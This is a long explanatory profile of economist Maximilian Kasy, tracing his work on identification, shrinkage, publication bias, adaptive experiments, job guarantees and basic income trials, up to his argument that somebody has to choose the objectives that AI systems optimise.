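# Maximilian Kasy: from econometrics to the political economy of AI

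## Vienna, Berkeley, UCLA and Harvard: training and econometrics up to 2019

Maximilian Kasy is Professor of Economics at the University of Oxford. His fields are econometrics (the statistical methods economists use to measure causes and effects), machine learning and economic inequality. In October 2025 the University of Chicago Press published his book *The Means of Prediction*, an argument about who controls artificial intelligence and who benefits from it. INET Oxford, the university's Institute for New Economic Thinking, lists his current interests as social foundations for statistics and machine learning, along with inequality, job guarantees and basic income.

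Kasy's account of AI grew out of his econometrics. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Not Inevitable*, a podcast interview about his book on AI, he described AI as optimisation, in which somebody picks a numerical goal and an algorithm uses some information to choose among a set of actions to make that number as large as possible. This leads him to ask who gets to pick the goal. Goal, actions and information are also the parts of a statistical decision problem, and Kasy had worked with such problems for years, on taxation, experiments and academic journals, before he wrote the book.

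### Degrees and posts

Kasy took magister degrees, roughly equivalent to master's degrees, in mathematics and in economics at the University of Vienna. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, for a master's in statistics and a PhD in economics. He completed the PhD in 2011, according to his entry in RePEc, an index of economists and their papers. He went on to hold posts at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and at Harvard.

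Biographies disagree about his rank at Harvard. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity lists him as a former assistant professor there, while on his speaker's page for the Metascience 2019 conference, *Max Kasy*, he introduced himself as an associate professor. American universities promote assistant professors to associate professor, so he most likely held both titles in turn and was an associate professor by 2019. While at Harvard he completed a habilitation, the qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of a full professor. The WU Department of Economics' *Annual Report 2018* lists it at WU Wien, Vienna's university of economics and business, with the thesis title "Shrinkage Estimation, Economic Theory, and Machine Learning".

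### Identification, decisions and welfare weights

Suppose a government wants to know how raising the minimum wage would affect employment. It could compare regions that raised their minimum wage with regions that did not. But if prosperous regions are more likely to raise it, the comparison mixes the effect of the wage with the effect of prosperity, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if one could work it out from unlimited data of the kind available. If the government had chosen at random which regions raised the wage, the same comparison would identify the effect, because prosperity would be the same on average in both groups.

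Identification still leaves the government with a noisy estimate and a choice to make. Statistical decision theory is the study of rules that turn data into decisions, judged by how well they serve a stated objective when the true state of the world is unknown. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, use a compact version that fits the example. Call the net benefit of the rise θ. The government can act (a = 1) or leave things alone (a = 0), and its objective function, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is a × θ. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that sums up what it believed before the study. If both the prior and the noise in the study follow the normal bell curve, the updated best guess is a weighted average:

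best guess = w × (study's estimate) + (1 − w) × (prior mean), where w = (prior variance) / (prior variance + squared standard error).

The standard error measures how far chance alone typically moves the estimate from the true value. A government might expect a net benefit of −1, with a prior standard deviation of 2, and then read a study that estimates +2. If the study's standard error is 2, then w is one half, the best guess is +0.5, and the government should raise the wage. If the estimate is still +2 but the standard error is 4, w falls to one fifth, the best guess is −0.4, and the government should not raise the wage.

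Calculating the net benefit also requires an ethical choice, since a minimum wage helps some people and hurts others. A social welfare function combines everyone's well-being into one measure, and welfare weights set how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. In a hypothetical group of 100 low-paid workers, a rise in the minimum wage gives 98 of them £20 more a week, while two lose their jobs and £300 a week each. Employers and customers bear the £1,960 in higher wages. With equal weights, the total is a loss of £600. If a pound to a low-paid worker counts double, the total is a weighted gain of £760. If a pound counts four times over for the two who lose their jobs, and still double for the other 98, the total is a loss of £440. These totals differ only because of the weights, since the facts about employment and wages are the same in each case. Kasy brought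 the empirical and ethical parts of this problem together in a 2016 article, *Partial identification, distributional preferences, and the welfare ranking of policies*. "Partial identification" means that the data can only narrow a quantity down to a range.

### Instrumental variables

Governments rarely set minimum wages at random, so economists look for substitutes for random assignment. Suppose a national formula sets part of each region's minimum wage for reasons unrelated to the local economy. The formula is then an instrument, because it shifts the wage and affects employment only through the wage. An economist can use only that part of the variation to estimate the wage's effect on employment. Several of Kasy's first papers, from 2009 onwards, concern instruments and related methods. His 2014 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* addressed a hard version of the problem, in which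 the treatment can take any value along a scale, as a wage can, and each unit may respond differently.

In 2017 the journal printed a five-page corrigendum to that article by Kasy, Stefan Hoderlein, Hajo Holzmann and Alexander Meister. RePEc lists the working-paper version with the words "DON'T CITE! SEE ERRATUM BELOW" in its title, and Kasy directs readers of the 2014 article to the correction in *Research*, the publication list on his website. The article's identification results should be read together with the corrigendum.

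### Shrinkage and the step towards machine learning

Kasy has described his move into machine learning as a natural step from statistics, and his courses changed in the same way. In *Teaching*, he lists applied econometrics at Harvard in 2017 and, by 2019, a doctoral course on causality and the foundations of machine learning. Shrinkage was the technical link between econometrics and machine learning.

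When an economist estimates hundreds of effects at once, the largest estimates are large partly by luck. Pulling them all towards zero introduces bias but reduces noise, and is often worthwhile. Most machine-learning methods for prediction do this in some form, called regularisation, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (Abadie and Kasy, 2017), an early version of an article published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2019, compares three common ways of doing it. Ridge multiplies every estimate by the same fraction. Lasso moves every estimate a fixed distance towards zero and sets those that would cross it to exactly zero. Pretesting keeps an estimate unchanged if it is statistically significant and otherwise replaces it with zero.

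Their yardstick was mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth. Abadie and Kasy found that ridge tends to do better than the other two when few of the true effects are exactly zero. A constructed calculation shows why, and where the other two come into their own. Measure everything in standard errors, so that the raw, unshrunk estimates have a mean squared error of 1, and tune each method as well as possible for the case at hand:

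| True effects | Ridge | Lasso | Pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around zero, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 80% exactly zero, 20% of size 3 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 90% exactly zero, 10% of size 10 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In the top row, ridge is the weighted average from the minimum-wage example with a prior mean of zero, and no other rule can beat it. Pretesting doesn't help there because it discards small effects that are real. Lasso performs best in the middle row, where many effects are zero but the rest overlap with the noise. In the bottom row, the real effects are so much larger than the noise that a threshold separates them from the zeros almost perfectly, while ridge can't shrink the zeros without also shrinking the large effects.

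A researcher with real data does not know which row applies. In machine learning, the usual practice is to use the data to choose the amount of shrinkage, for instance by holding back some observations and keeping the setting that predicts them best. The target also does not have to be zero. In another 2019 article, Kasy and Pirmin Fessler shrank estimates towards the predictions of economic theory, so that the theory influences the estimates but does not fully determine them.

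### Publication bias

Publication bias is the distortion of the published record that occurs because some results are more likely to be published than others. It resembles a pretest applied to a whole literature, in that academic journals publish significant findings while many others remain unpublished. Unlike with a pretest, readers see nothing in place of the missing results.

To see how large publication bias can be, suppose 1,000 teams each study an effect whose true size is one standard error. Researchers usually call an estimate significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and about 170 of the 1,000 estimates will be that far from zero by chance. If journals publish all 170 of these studies and a tenth of the other 830, they publish 253 in total. About 67% of the published studies are significant, compared with 17% of all the studies carried out. Even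 though no team did anything wrong, the average published estimate is nearly 1.9 standard errors, almost twice the true effect.

In *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019), Kasy and Isaiah Andrews, an econometrician then also at Harvard, used the same one-in-ten rule to illustrate their method. The method centres on the publication probability p(z), the chance that a study is published given its z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Selection multiplies the bell curve of possible results by p(z), so favoured results become over-represented. Only relative probabilities matter, because halving every study's chance of publication would leave the mix of published results unchanged. But p(z) seems to depend on studies nobody can see. Andrews and Kasy treated this as an identification problem and solved it in two ways.

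One solution is to use replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment on a new sample. If the two samples are the same size and journals do not select, original and replication are interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. In the constructed example, there are about 141 pairs of each kind. After selection, all 141 pairs with a significant original remain, but only 14 with an insignificant one. This ten-to-one ratio equals the journals' preference for significant results, and it can be calculated without seeing any unpublished studies. The true effects need not be equal, and Andrews and Kasy extend the argument to replications with larger or smaller samples. The method requires that replications are published regardless of their results. That is plausible when a project replicates a fixed set of papers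 and reports all the results together, but much less so when replications are published only if they debunk the original.

Their other method needs only the published estimates and standard errors that a meta-study collects. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise ones with extra noise added. If journals favor significant results, small estimates with large standard errors will be underrepresented, and the pattern of missing estimates reveals p(z). The method relies on the strong assumption that studies with small standard errors do not examine systematically different effects. This would fail if, for example, researchers recruited larger samples where they expected smaller effects. The two methods gave similar answers in both literatures in the paper's main text that had replications, which is the best evidence for trusting the meta-study method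 elsewhere.

Given p(z), Andrews and Kasy correct each published estimate by finding the true effect for which that estimate would be the median published result. Under the one-in-ten rule, an estimate of 2.0 standard errors, just above the significance threshold, becomes about 0.7. An estimate of 2.5 becomes about 1.8, and at 5 the adjustment is almost zero. They build corrected confidence intervals in the same way.

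They first applied the method to laboratory experiments in economics, using 18 papers from two leading journals that Camerer and colleagues had replicated in 2016. They estimated that insignificant results were about 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones. The standard error is almost as large as the estimate, so the exact figure is uncertain, but they could firmly reject the hypothesis of no selection. The replicators had also picked the most important significant finding from each paper, so the estimate reflects that choice as well as editors' preferences. Correcting for selection raised the number of confidence intervals that included zero from two of the 18 to 12.

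For psychology, Andrews and Kasy used 73 of the 100 replications that the Open Science Collaboration reported in 2015. Results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times more likely to be published than results that missed the 10% level, and nearly five times more likely than results between the two. Correcting for this selection cut the number of confidence intervals that excluded zero from 62 to 28. Psychology had the worse replication record, with significant findings that were not significant when repeated in 43 of the 73 studies, against eight of the 18 in economics. But Andrews and Kasy did not find much difference in selection between the two fields. Their noisy estimates put the typical true effect in psychology, relative to the standard error, at about half the size of that in economics, and small effects replicate badly whatever journals choose to publish. In the example above,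 a significant finding would have only about a 17% chance of a significant replication even if journals published everything.

The third application returns to the minimum wage. Wolfson and Belman had gathered 1,000 estimates of its effect on employment from 37 American studies. Studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those that found no significant effect. It is unclear whether journals also disfavoured studies that found significant job gains, because that estimate varied greatly with the details of the model. Without a correction for selection, the average study implied that a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts employment by about 0.41%. The corrected figure is 0.18%. The evidence of selection is weaker here than for the experiments, because a standard older test, which regresses estimates on their standard errors, did not reject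 the absence of selection.

If the underlying studies compare prosperous regions with poor ones, every version of the method yields a cleaner estimate, but of the wrong quantity. Some forms of p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the most significant, also violate the basic model's assumptions. The two authors developed an extension for those cases, and their tests did not reject the simpler model in any of their applications.

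### Which findings deserve publication

Kasy did not conclude from these results that journals should ignore findings and judge only a study's question and design. The supplement to the working paper *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) already contained a small model of optimal publication decisions. By July 2018, he and Alexander Frankel of the University of Chicago had drafted a full paper on the subject, which appeared in 2022.

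Frankel and Kasy assume that publication has a downside, such as drawing attention from other studies, and that its benefit is better policy. The government in the earlier example expects a net benefit of −1 from a higher minimum wage and will leave the wage alone unless it learns something new. The study with a standard error of 4 moved its best guess only to −0.4, so policy stays the same and publication has no benefit. The study with a standard error of 2 moved the guess to +0.5 and changed the decision, so a journal should publish it if the downside is below 0.5. For a choice along a scale, such as a tax rate, the best rule is to publish results far enough from prior expectations in either direction. The cut-off depends on the downside and benefit of publication and has no particular connection with the 5% level.

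This rule selects on findings, so it causes the distortions that Andrews and Kasy measured. Frankel and Kasy prove that standard methods of inference fail for published studies whenever the chance of publication depends in any way on the estimate. Journals that want these methods to remain valid can favour precise studies, but they cannot take the result into account. Frankel and Kasy also found one good reason to publish null results. When more evidence will arrive later, publishing a precise null result now keeps policymakers from overreacting to a later noisy finding.

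Their model does not consider researchers' incentives to choose topics or manipulate results to suit the rule. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) adds these incentives and finds that the best rule depends on the researcher's cost of doing research and on how easily results can be manipulated. The optimal policy reduces the bunching of results around the publication cut-off but does not eliminate it.

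In *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, Kasy (2021) traced such disagreements about reform to different objectives for publishing. An editor who wants to inform decision-makers has reason to favour surprising findings, while one who doubts the studies' quality and wants above all to avoid printing false results has reason to favour unsurprising ones.

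## Experiments designed to choose policies and raise welfare, 2016 to 2026

The best way to assign people to treatments in an experiment depends on what the experiment is for. Kasy treats choosing the assignment as another problem in statistical decision theory. Between 2016 and 2026 he worked with several objectives, each of which led to a different design.

### When not to randomise

Most academic experimenters want a precise estimate of a treatment's effect. In *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize* (2016), Kasy concluded that random assignment is usually not the best way to get one. His example has four people with baseline scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each person's outcome is their score, plus 1 if they are treated, plus noise with a variance of 1. The researcher compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated people. If she treats the two people with the highest scores,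 her estimate will be too high by 2 on average, because they would have done better anyway. If she treats the people with scores 0 and 3, or those with 1 and 2, both groups have the same average baseline score and this error disappears.

Picking two of the four at random gives a mean squared error of 2.7. Pairing neighbours and tossing a coin within each pair reduces it to 1.5, and choosing only between the two balanced assignments reduces it to 1. In general, a random procedure's expected error is a weighted average of the expected errors of the assignments it might produce. An average cannot be lower than its smallest component, so some fixed assignment always does at least as well. Kasy (2018), in *Causality and randomization*, compared random assignment to adding noise to an estimator, which nobody would do.

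A researcher can identify a treatment's effect without randomising if she assigns treatment using only characteristics she has recorded. Among people who share those characteristics, treatment is then unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Kasy also allowed the researcher to choose at random among several near-best assignments, which still permits statistical tests based on randomisation, and to add a final coin toss, which guards against manipulation of the baseline data.

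An economist who responded on a World Bank blog to an earlier version of the paper thought the gains too small to be worth the trouble. Incomes and profits often have a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with their baseline values, so even perfect balance on the baseline can remove at most 9% to 25% of the variation in outcomes. In data on small firms in Sri Lanka, careful balancing was barely distinguishable from simple randomisation once the sample reached 300. It also made standard errors harder to calculate. The economist would consider optimising only for tiny samples and for persistent outcomes such as test scores.

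Kasy's proof leaves out another reason to randomise. It ranks assignments by a single criterion, such as one set of prior beliefs, but a researcher often has to convince readers who hold other beliefs and may suspect her of choosing a convenient assignment. Kasy's later trials in Austria and Germany did randomise, within matched pairs or similar groups. In the four-person example, pairing achieves about 70% of the possible gain over picking two people at random.

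### Choosing a policy or helping participants

A government running a trial may care more about picking the right programme than about getting precise estimates. Regret is the welfare lost by not making the best available choice. Suppose three training programmes get 30%, 28% and 10% of people into work. If the government adopts the 28% programme, its policy regret is 2 percentage points. Regret can also be calculated for the people in the trial. If a third of them go into each programme, their average regret is about 7 points, compared with putting everyone in the best one.

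Equal groups suit a researcher who wants to know the effect of each of the three programmes. A government that only wants the best one should soon stop assigning participants to the 10% programme and concentrate on comparing the 30% and 28% programmes. If the participants' own welfare matters most, the experimenter should quickly move people into whichever programme seems to be working. The last two aims call for an adaptive experiment, which runs in stages and uses earlier results to decide how to assign later participants.

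The standard method for helping participants is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and is now common in online advertising. It gives each treatment a share of new participants equal to the current probability that it is the best treatment. In *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021), Kasy and Anja Sautmann modified this method for a government that will choose one policy at the end of the experiment, and called their version exploration sampling.

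### Exploration sampling

The method is simplest when each outcome is either a success or a failure. Before the first wave, the experimenter treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely for each treatment. After each wave, the experimenter uses Bayes' rule to update the probability distribution of each treatment's success rate, based on the results so far. A computer then draws one rate per treatment from these distributions, records which is highest, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a treatment has the highest rate is p, the probability that it is the best. The experimenter divides the next wave among the treatments in proportion to p × (1 − p).

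If three treatments have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the best, exploration sampling multiplies each probability by one minus itself, which gives 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09. Dividing these by their sum, 0.54, gives shares of about 44%, 39% and 17%. Thompson sampling would assign 60%, 30% and 10%. The difference grows as evidence accumulates. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, Thompson sampling assigns 98% of the next wave to the leading treatment, while exploration sampling assigns it just under 50% and each of the others about 25%.

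The extra participants for the rivals help because the final choice depends on comparing treatments. If 980 people receive the leading treatment and 10 receive each rival, adding another 100 to the leader hardly improves the comparison, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the groups of 10. Thompson sampling assigns most participants to the leading treatment, so evidence on whether it is the best accumulates very slowly. This benefits the participants but may lead to a worse choice of policy.

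Kasy and Sautmann tested the methods in simulations based on three published experiments in development economics, treating the success rates observed in those experiments as the truth. These are the results for one of them, by Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, with about 1,000 participants in ten waves:

| Method | Chose the best policy | Policy regret (percentage points) | Participants' regret (percentage points) |
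|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration sampling | 98.9% | 0.08 | 7.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 98.2% | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| Equal groups | 93.3% | 0.51 | 17.8 |

Most of the improvement in policy choice comes from adapting treatment assignment at all, and switching from Thompson sampling to exploration sampling adds a little more. The gains were smaller in the other two cases. Where several of the best treatments were about equally effective, exploration sampling found the best one 59% of the time, compared with 53% for equal-sized groups.

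The field test took place in India in June 2019. Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, wanted to know how best to enrol rice farmers in one state. It compared automated calls at 10 am and 6:30 pm, each with no text message beforehand, a text an hour ahead or a text a day ahead. A call succeeded if the farmer answered five questions. Over 17 waves and 10,000 phone numbers, the 10 am call with a text an hour ahead had the highest success rate, 19.3%, and went to 3,931 farmers. The evening call without a text succeeded about 14.5% of the time and went to only 366.

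The probability that the winning method was the best was about 75%. The two next-best methods succeeded about 18% of the time, so a wrong choice would probably lower the success rate only slightly. Kasy and Sautmann also estimated that the adaptive design raised the success rate within the experiment from 17.15% to 18.04%, or about 90 more completed calls.

### The error in the theorem

The 2021 article included a theorem about what happens as the number of waves in an experiment grows. The share of participants who receive the best treatment approaches half, and the rest are divided among the other treatments so that each becomes equally easy to rule out. Kasy and Sautmann claimed that expected policy regret then shrinks exponentially, at the fastest rate possible for any method that gives half the sample to the best treatment. Within months, Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy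 Choice and Best Arm Identification*, found faults in the proof and a counterexample to the claim about regret.

Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*, accepted the counterexample and used an artificial assignment rule to show what had gone wrong. Under this rule, an experiment with T waves has a 1/T chance of giving almost everyone the worst treatment. This becomes rare as T grows, so the treatment shares still converge to the right values. But the chance of picking the wrong policy cannot fall much faster than 1/T, which is far slower than exponential decay.

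Under the corrected theorem, the probability that the experimenter assigns to the best treatment approaches one as fast as possible when half the sample receives that treatment. The regret she should expect given her data falls at least as quickly. The theorem no longer guarantees this rate for average regret over many repetitions of the experiment. The existing proof of a counterexample needs more than 10^347 treatments, although Kasy and Sautmann presume that counterexamples with fewer treatments exist. Their simulations measured average regret directly and do not depend on the theorem, so they are the better reason to use the method with a few treatments.

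Exploration sampling also assumes a short list of policies, but many policies vary along a scale and have to fit a budget. In *Experimental Design for Policy Choice*, Higbee (2026) uses a first wave of data to identify which unknowns matter most for such a choice, then designs a second wave to measure them. Using data from Progresa, a programme that paid families to keep their children in school, he estimates that this design would cut regret by up to 70% compared with the original experiment. This reduction is equivalent to raising the graduation rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

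### Job-search help in Jordan

Kasy and Sautmann could ignore participants' welfare because the participants were few compared with the population the policy would eventually serve. That is harder to justify when the participants are poor refugees looking for work. In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (2024), Caria, Gordon, Kasy and colleagues therefore tried both to help participants and to learn how well each treatment worked. They assigned 20% of participants evenly among three treatments and a control group, and the other 80% by Thompson sampling. Every option kept at least a 5% chance of assignment, so the researchers could keep learning about all of them.

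The rule also ran separately for 16 groups, defined by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. Because some groups were small, the researchers estimated each treatment's success in a group as a weighted average of the results in that group and in the others. This is a form of the shrinkage Kasy had studied earlier. Between February and November 2019 they enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians. The treatments were a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92), information about interviews and workers' rights, and a planning calendar with reminders to encourage job search.

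After six weeks, none of the three had a significant effect on employment. Giving each group its best treatment would have raised employment by an estimated 1 percentage point, from a very low base, but the evidence that targeting beats a single treatment for everyone is only suggestive. By four months, however, the cash had raised employment among Syrians by 3.8 percentage points, a 70% increase, and their earnings by 65%. The other two treatments helped Syrians at two months, but the effects then faded. No treatment raised employment or earnings among Jordanians. A pandemic lockdown prevented the planned six-month survey, so it is unknown how long the cash's benefits lasted.

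The algorithm aimed to maximize employment after six weeks, because a later measure would have arrived too late to guide much of the experiment. It worked as designed, but employment at six weeks hardly responded to any treatment and missed most of the benefit, so the algorithm had little to learn from and the overall shares stayed close to 25% each. In simulations that used employment after two months instead, it quickly moved people to the better treatments and could have doubled the employment gains of an ordinary trial.

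### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job in the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lukas Lehner, a social policy researcher, helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Marienthal, now part of Gramatneusiedl, is the factory village that Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied in the early 1930s, after its only large employer had closed. Their book became a classic account of what unemployment does to people beyond the loss of income.

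After about eight weeks of preparation, participants started work, most of them in a social enterprise that carried out projects for the municipality. They earned at least the minimum set by collective bargaining. The programme was voluntary, and no one who was offered a job after the preparation turned it down.

With only 62 people in the initial cohort, Kasy and Lehner combined three comparisons. They matched participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They also compared the whole municipality with a "synthetic" one, a weighted mix of similar towns with weights fixed in advance. Finally, they interviewed unemployed people in three of those towns, who would never become eligible.

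Participation greatly improved income and economic security. It also gave people more structure to their days, more social contact, a stronger sense of shared purpose and more recognition from others, the benefits of work that Jahoda had described. As the researchers had expected, it did not change attitudes such as patience or trust, and it had little or no effect on physical health. These results make it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

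Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise. If every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, short-term unemployment would have risen from 3% to about 4.5%. The researchers could have detected that rise, but they could easily have missed a much smaller displacement. People showed no sign of delaying finding work to qualify, since the newly unemployed left unemployment faster than those in the comparison towns.

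The randomised comparison covers only a few months, because the second group then started work too. Conclusions about later years and the wider labour market are based on comparisons with other towns. The 2025 manuscript said that higher participant incomes fully matched the programme's cost, but *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity policy brief by Kasy and Lehner, puts the net public cost at €220 per participant per month and the income gain at €153. On those figures, the state spent about €1.44 for each extra euro that participants received, and the case for the programme depends on how much one values inclusion and dignity.

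### Basic income in Germany

In the German trial, a non-profit called Mein Grundeinkommen paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, with no conditions. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with a control group of 1,580 people. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* gives the total number of recipients as 122. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 40, lived alone and was not unemployed at the start.

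Employment did not change, and the data rule out effects larger than 5 percentage points in either direction. This finding is more reliable than those of many cash trials because it draws on social security records as well as surveys. Recipients were no more likely to change jobs, which surprised the researchers. They reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% moved to part-time work, though this shift was not statistically significant. Another 3% or so enrolled in training or education.

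The state lost an estimated €90 or so a month in taxes and social contributions per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, so a euro of basic income cost it about €1.075. In a standard tax model, the transfer is then worthwhile if the recipients' welfare weight exceeds the cost of raising public money by more than 7.5%. But the study had only 107 recipients, and the confidence interval for the lost revenue includes both zero and larger losses.

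The effects on well-being were much clearer. In *Cash transfers, mental health and agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found large improvements in mental health and life satisfaction. Recipients felt more in control of their lives, saved and gave away more, slept more and spent more time with friends. A substantial part of the improvement in well-being lasted after the payments ended. Several recent trials in the United States and Canada found weaker effects on mental health or none, and the German team suspects that those payments were too small or unpredictable for people to change their lives. The German trial cannot test this explanation because all its recipients got the same amount.

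The German experiment also cannot show how a permanent basic income would work. The recipients knew the money would stop after three years, and private donors paid for it, so nobody's taxes went up. An American trial by Vivalt and colleagues found that labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points, which is another reason not to assume the German result holds everywhere.

### Learning when welfare is hidden

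Exploration sampling and the Jordan experiment both rely on observing the outcome the experimenter wants to improve. But when economists assess a tax, they usually add public revenue to taxpayers' well-being, which nobody can observe directly. In *Adaptive maximization of social welfare* (*Econometrica*, 2025), Kasy, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Roberto Colomboni studied how a government could learn the best policy without observing that well-being directly.

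Suppose 100 people may each buy one unit of a taxed product. At a tax of £4, 60 people buy it, and at £6, 49 do. Raising the tax from £4 to £6 therefore increases revenue by £54, from £240 to £294. The 49 who keep buying lose £2 each, or £98 in total. The loss to the 11 who stop depends on the highest tax they would have paid. If it was just over £4, they lose almost nothing, but if it was nearly £6, they lose almost £2 each, which brings the total loss to buyers to about £120. If a pound to buyers counts half as much as a pound of revenue, that loss is worth between £49 and £60. The net effect of the increase is therefore somewhere between a gain of about £5 and a loss of about £6, and testing only £4 and £6, however many times, will not show whether it is a gain or a loss.

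To compare two tax rates, the government has to try rates in between and see when people stop buying. In the standard multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, playing a machine reveals all one needs to know about its payoff, so an algorithm can concentrate on the options that still look good. The government, however, may have to keep testing rates it already knows are poor in order to compare two good ones.

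Roughly, if the government spends n periods testing poor tax rates, it loses welfare in proportion to n. Its estimate of welfare then has an error of about 1/√n, which leads to a further loss of about T/√n over the rest of the T periods. The total loss, or regret, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and it then also grows as T^(2/3). Kasy and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can do better in general and give one that achieves this rate. In the standard bandit problem, regret grows only as T^(1/2). Over a million periods, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 in the tax problem and 1,000 in the standard one. The government can achieve the lower rate if people's responses are stable over time and welfare rises smoothly to a single peak and then falls as the tax increases, because it can then narrow in on the peak.

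### The case for unconditional outside options

Kasy favours both basic income and job guarantees, and his main argument is about power. An outside option is the best alternative a person has if a relationship with an employer, a partner or a welfare office ends. Kasy and Lehner's 2023 talk on the Austrian programme, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, listed "unconditional outside options" first among the possible advantages, and the idea is central to their 2026 brief.

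In a simple bargaining model, a job guarantee raises wages by improving the worker's best alternative. Suppose a job produces €2,400 a month and the worker's best alternative is worth €1,000 to her. If she and her employer split the surplus equally, she earns €1,700. A guaranteed job worth €1,400 to her would raise her wage to €1,900, even if she never took it. The guarantee would also mean that nobody had to accept a job worse than the guaranteed one.

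A basic income works less directly, because people receive it whether or not they work. Bernhard and colleagues show that it would not affect recipients' bargaining with employers at all if an extra euro were always worth the same to them. It strengthens their position because losing a wage hurts less when €1,200 still arrives every month. Benefits that depend on having a job, such as the American Earned Income Tax Credit, weaken workers' position, because a worker who quits loses the benefit as well as the wage.

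The brief also rejects the argument that work requirements help claimants because work is good for people. If people choose what is best for them, as economists usually assume, a requirement can only remove options. That assumption is disputable, but people in Marienthal took the jobs voluntarily.

Some supporters of job guarantees worry that a basic income would let employers cut wages, since workers could live on less. Kasy and Lehner reply in their brief that in standard models wages fall only if workers' alternatives get worse or more people look for work, and a basic income should cause neither. They concede that wages could also fall if workers with a secure income paid less attention to them, which would give employers more market power. However, in one version of the German study's model, a small basic income makes workers choosier about jobs, but a large enough one makes them less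 choosy.

As evidence, the brief cites the German trial, in which employment held up and recipients' stated willingness to accept a pay cut before quitting hardly changed. This counts against the fear that a basic income would lower wages. But recipients did not change jobs more often, so the trial gives little support to the hope that a basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining position. A trial of 107 people in a country of more than 80 million also cannot show what would happen to wages if every worker had a basic income.

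Kasy and Lehner see the two policies as complements, with a basic income as a floor for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people who also lack the contact, structure and recognition that work can bring. They base this on the different benefits they found among long-term unemployed Austrians and young, single Germans who were not unemployed. Neither trial let participants choose between a job and the cash.

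## The move to Oxford and the turn to algorithmic fairness and AI, 2019 to 2024

For a long time Kasy approached inequality and statistical method as largely separate subjects. He told the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research centre at the City University of New York, that AI brought them together. His experiment in Jordan had already combined them, using a learning algorithm to help refugees find work, but there he and his colleagues chose what the algorithm would maximise. From 2019 he wrote more and more about algorithms whose objectives employers, courts and technology companies had chosen.

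He moved from Harvard to Oxford at about the same time. In August 2019 he still signed his work as an associate professor at Harvard, and by July 2020 the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation where he was a fellow, was introducing him as an associate professor at Oxford. Oxford gives that title to most of its senior academics, according to *Associate Professorships of Economics*, its 2019 job advertisement on EconJobMarket. He was a full professor by the time of the 2025 interview.

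According to his *Curriculum Vitae* page, Kasy coordinates the Machine Learning and Economics Group at Oxford. He dates the group's open reading group to 2021 and also lists a 2022 course on nonlinear econometrics for second-year doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The conferences he lists show the same shift in interests, with one on machine learning and economic inequality in 2021 and one on the social foundations of statistics and machine learning in 2023.

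### Data cannot choose the objective

*No Data in the Void* (Kasy, 2019) starts from the definition of AI in a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They describe a rational agent as a system that picks the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given the information it receives and any knowledge its designers built in. Kasy points out that this is very close to statistical decision theory, with the performance measure as the objective function.

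Somebody has to choose the objective and the list of possible actions before the data can be useful. The data can't supply welfare weights, for example, and leaving the decision to the market is still a choice of weights, because markets weight people in proportion to their disposable income. Kasy wanted public debate and a democratic process to settle such questions, though he added that a majority vote is no substitute for moral judgement. His own judgement was that economists should side with those who are worse off.

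His example from AI was software that employment agencies use to match people to jobs, designed to maximise the share of proposals that end in employment. Suppose the software can offer an unemployed engineer a job that fits her skills, pays £2,800 a month and has a 50% chance of working out, or a warehouse job that pays £1,900 and has an 80% chance. If she gets £1,000 a month while out of work, her expected income is £1,900 with the engineering job and £1,720 with the warehouse job. The software will still propose the warehouse job because it is more likely to work out. If the agency also penalises people who refuse proposals, she may have to take it. Kasy feared that such systems would push people into jobs below their skills, erode those skills and lower wages, although he offered no evidence on how often this happened.

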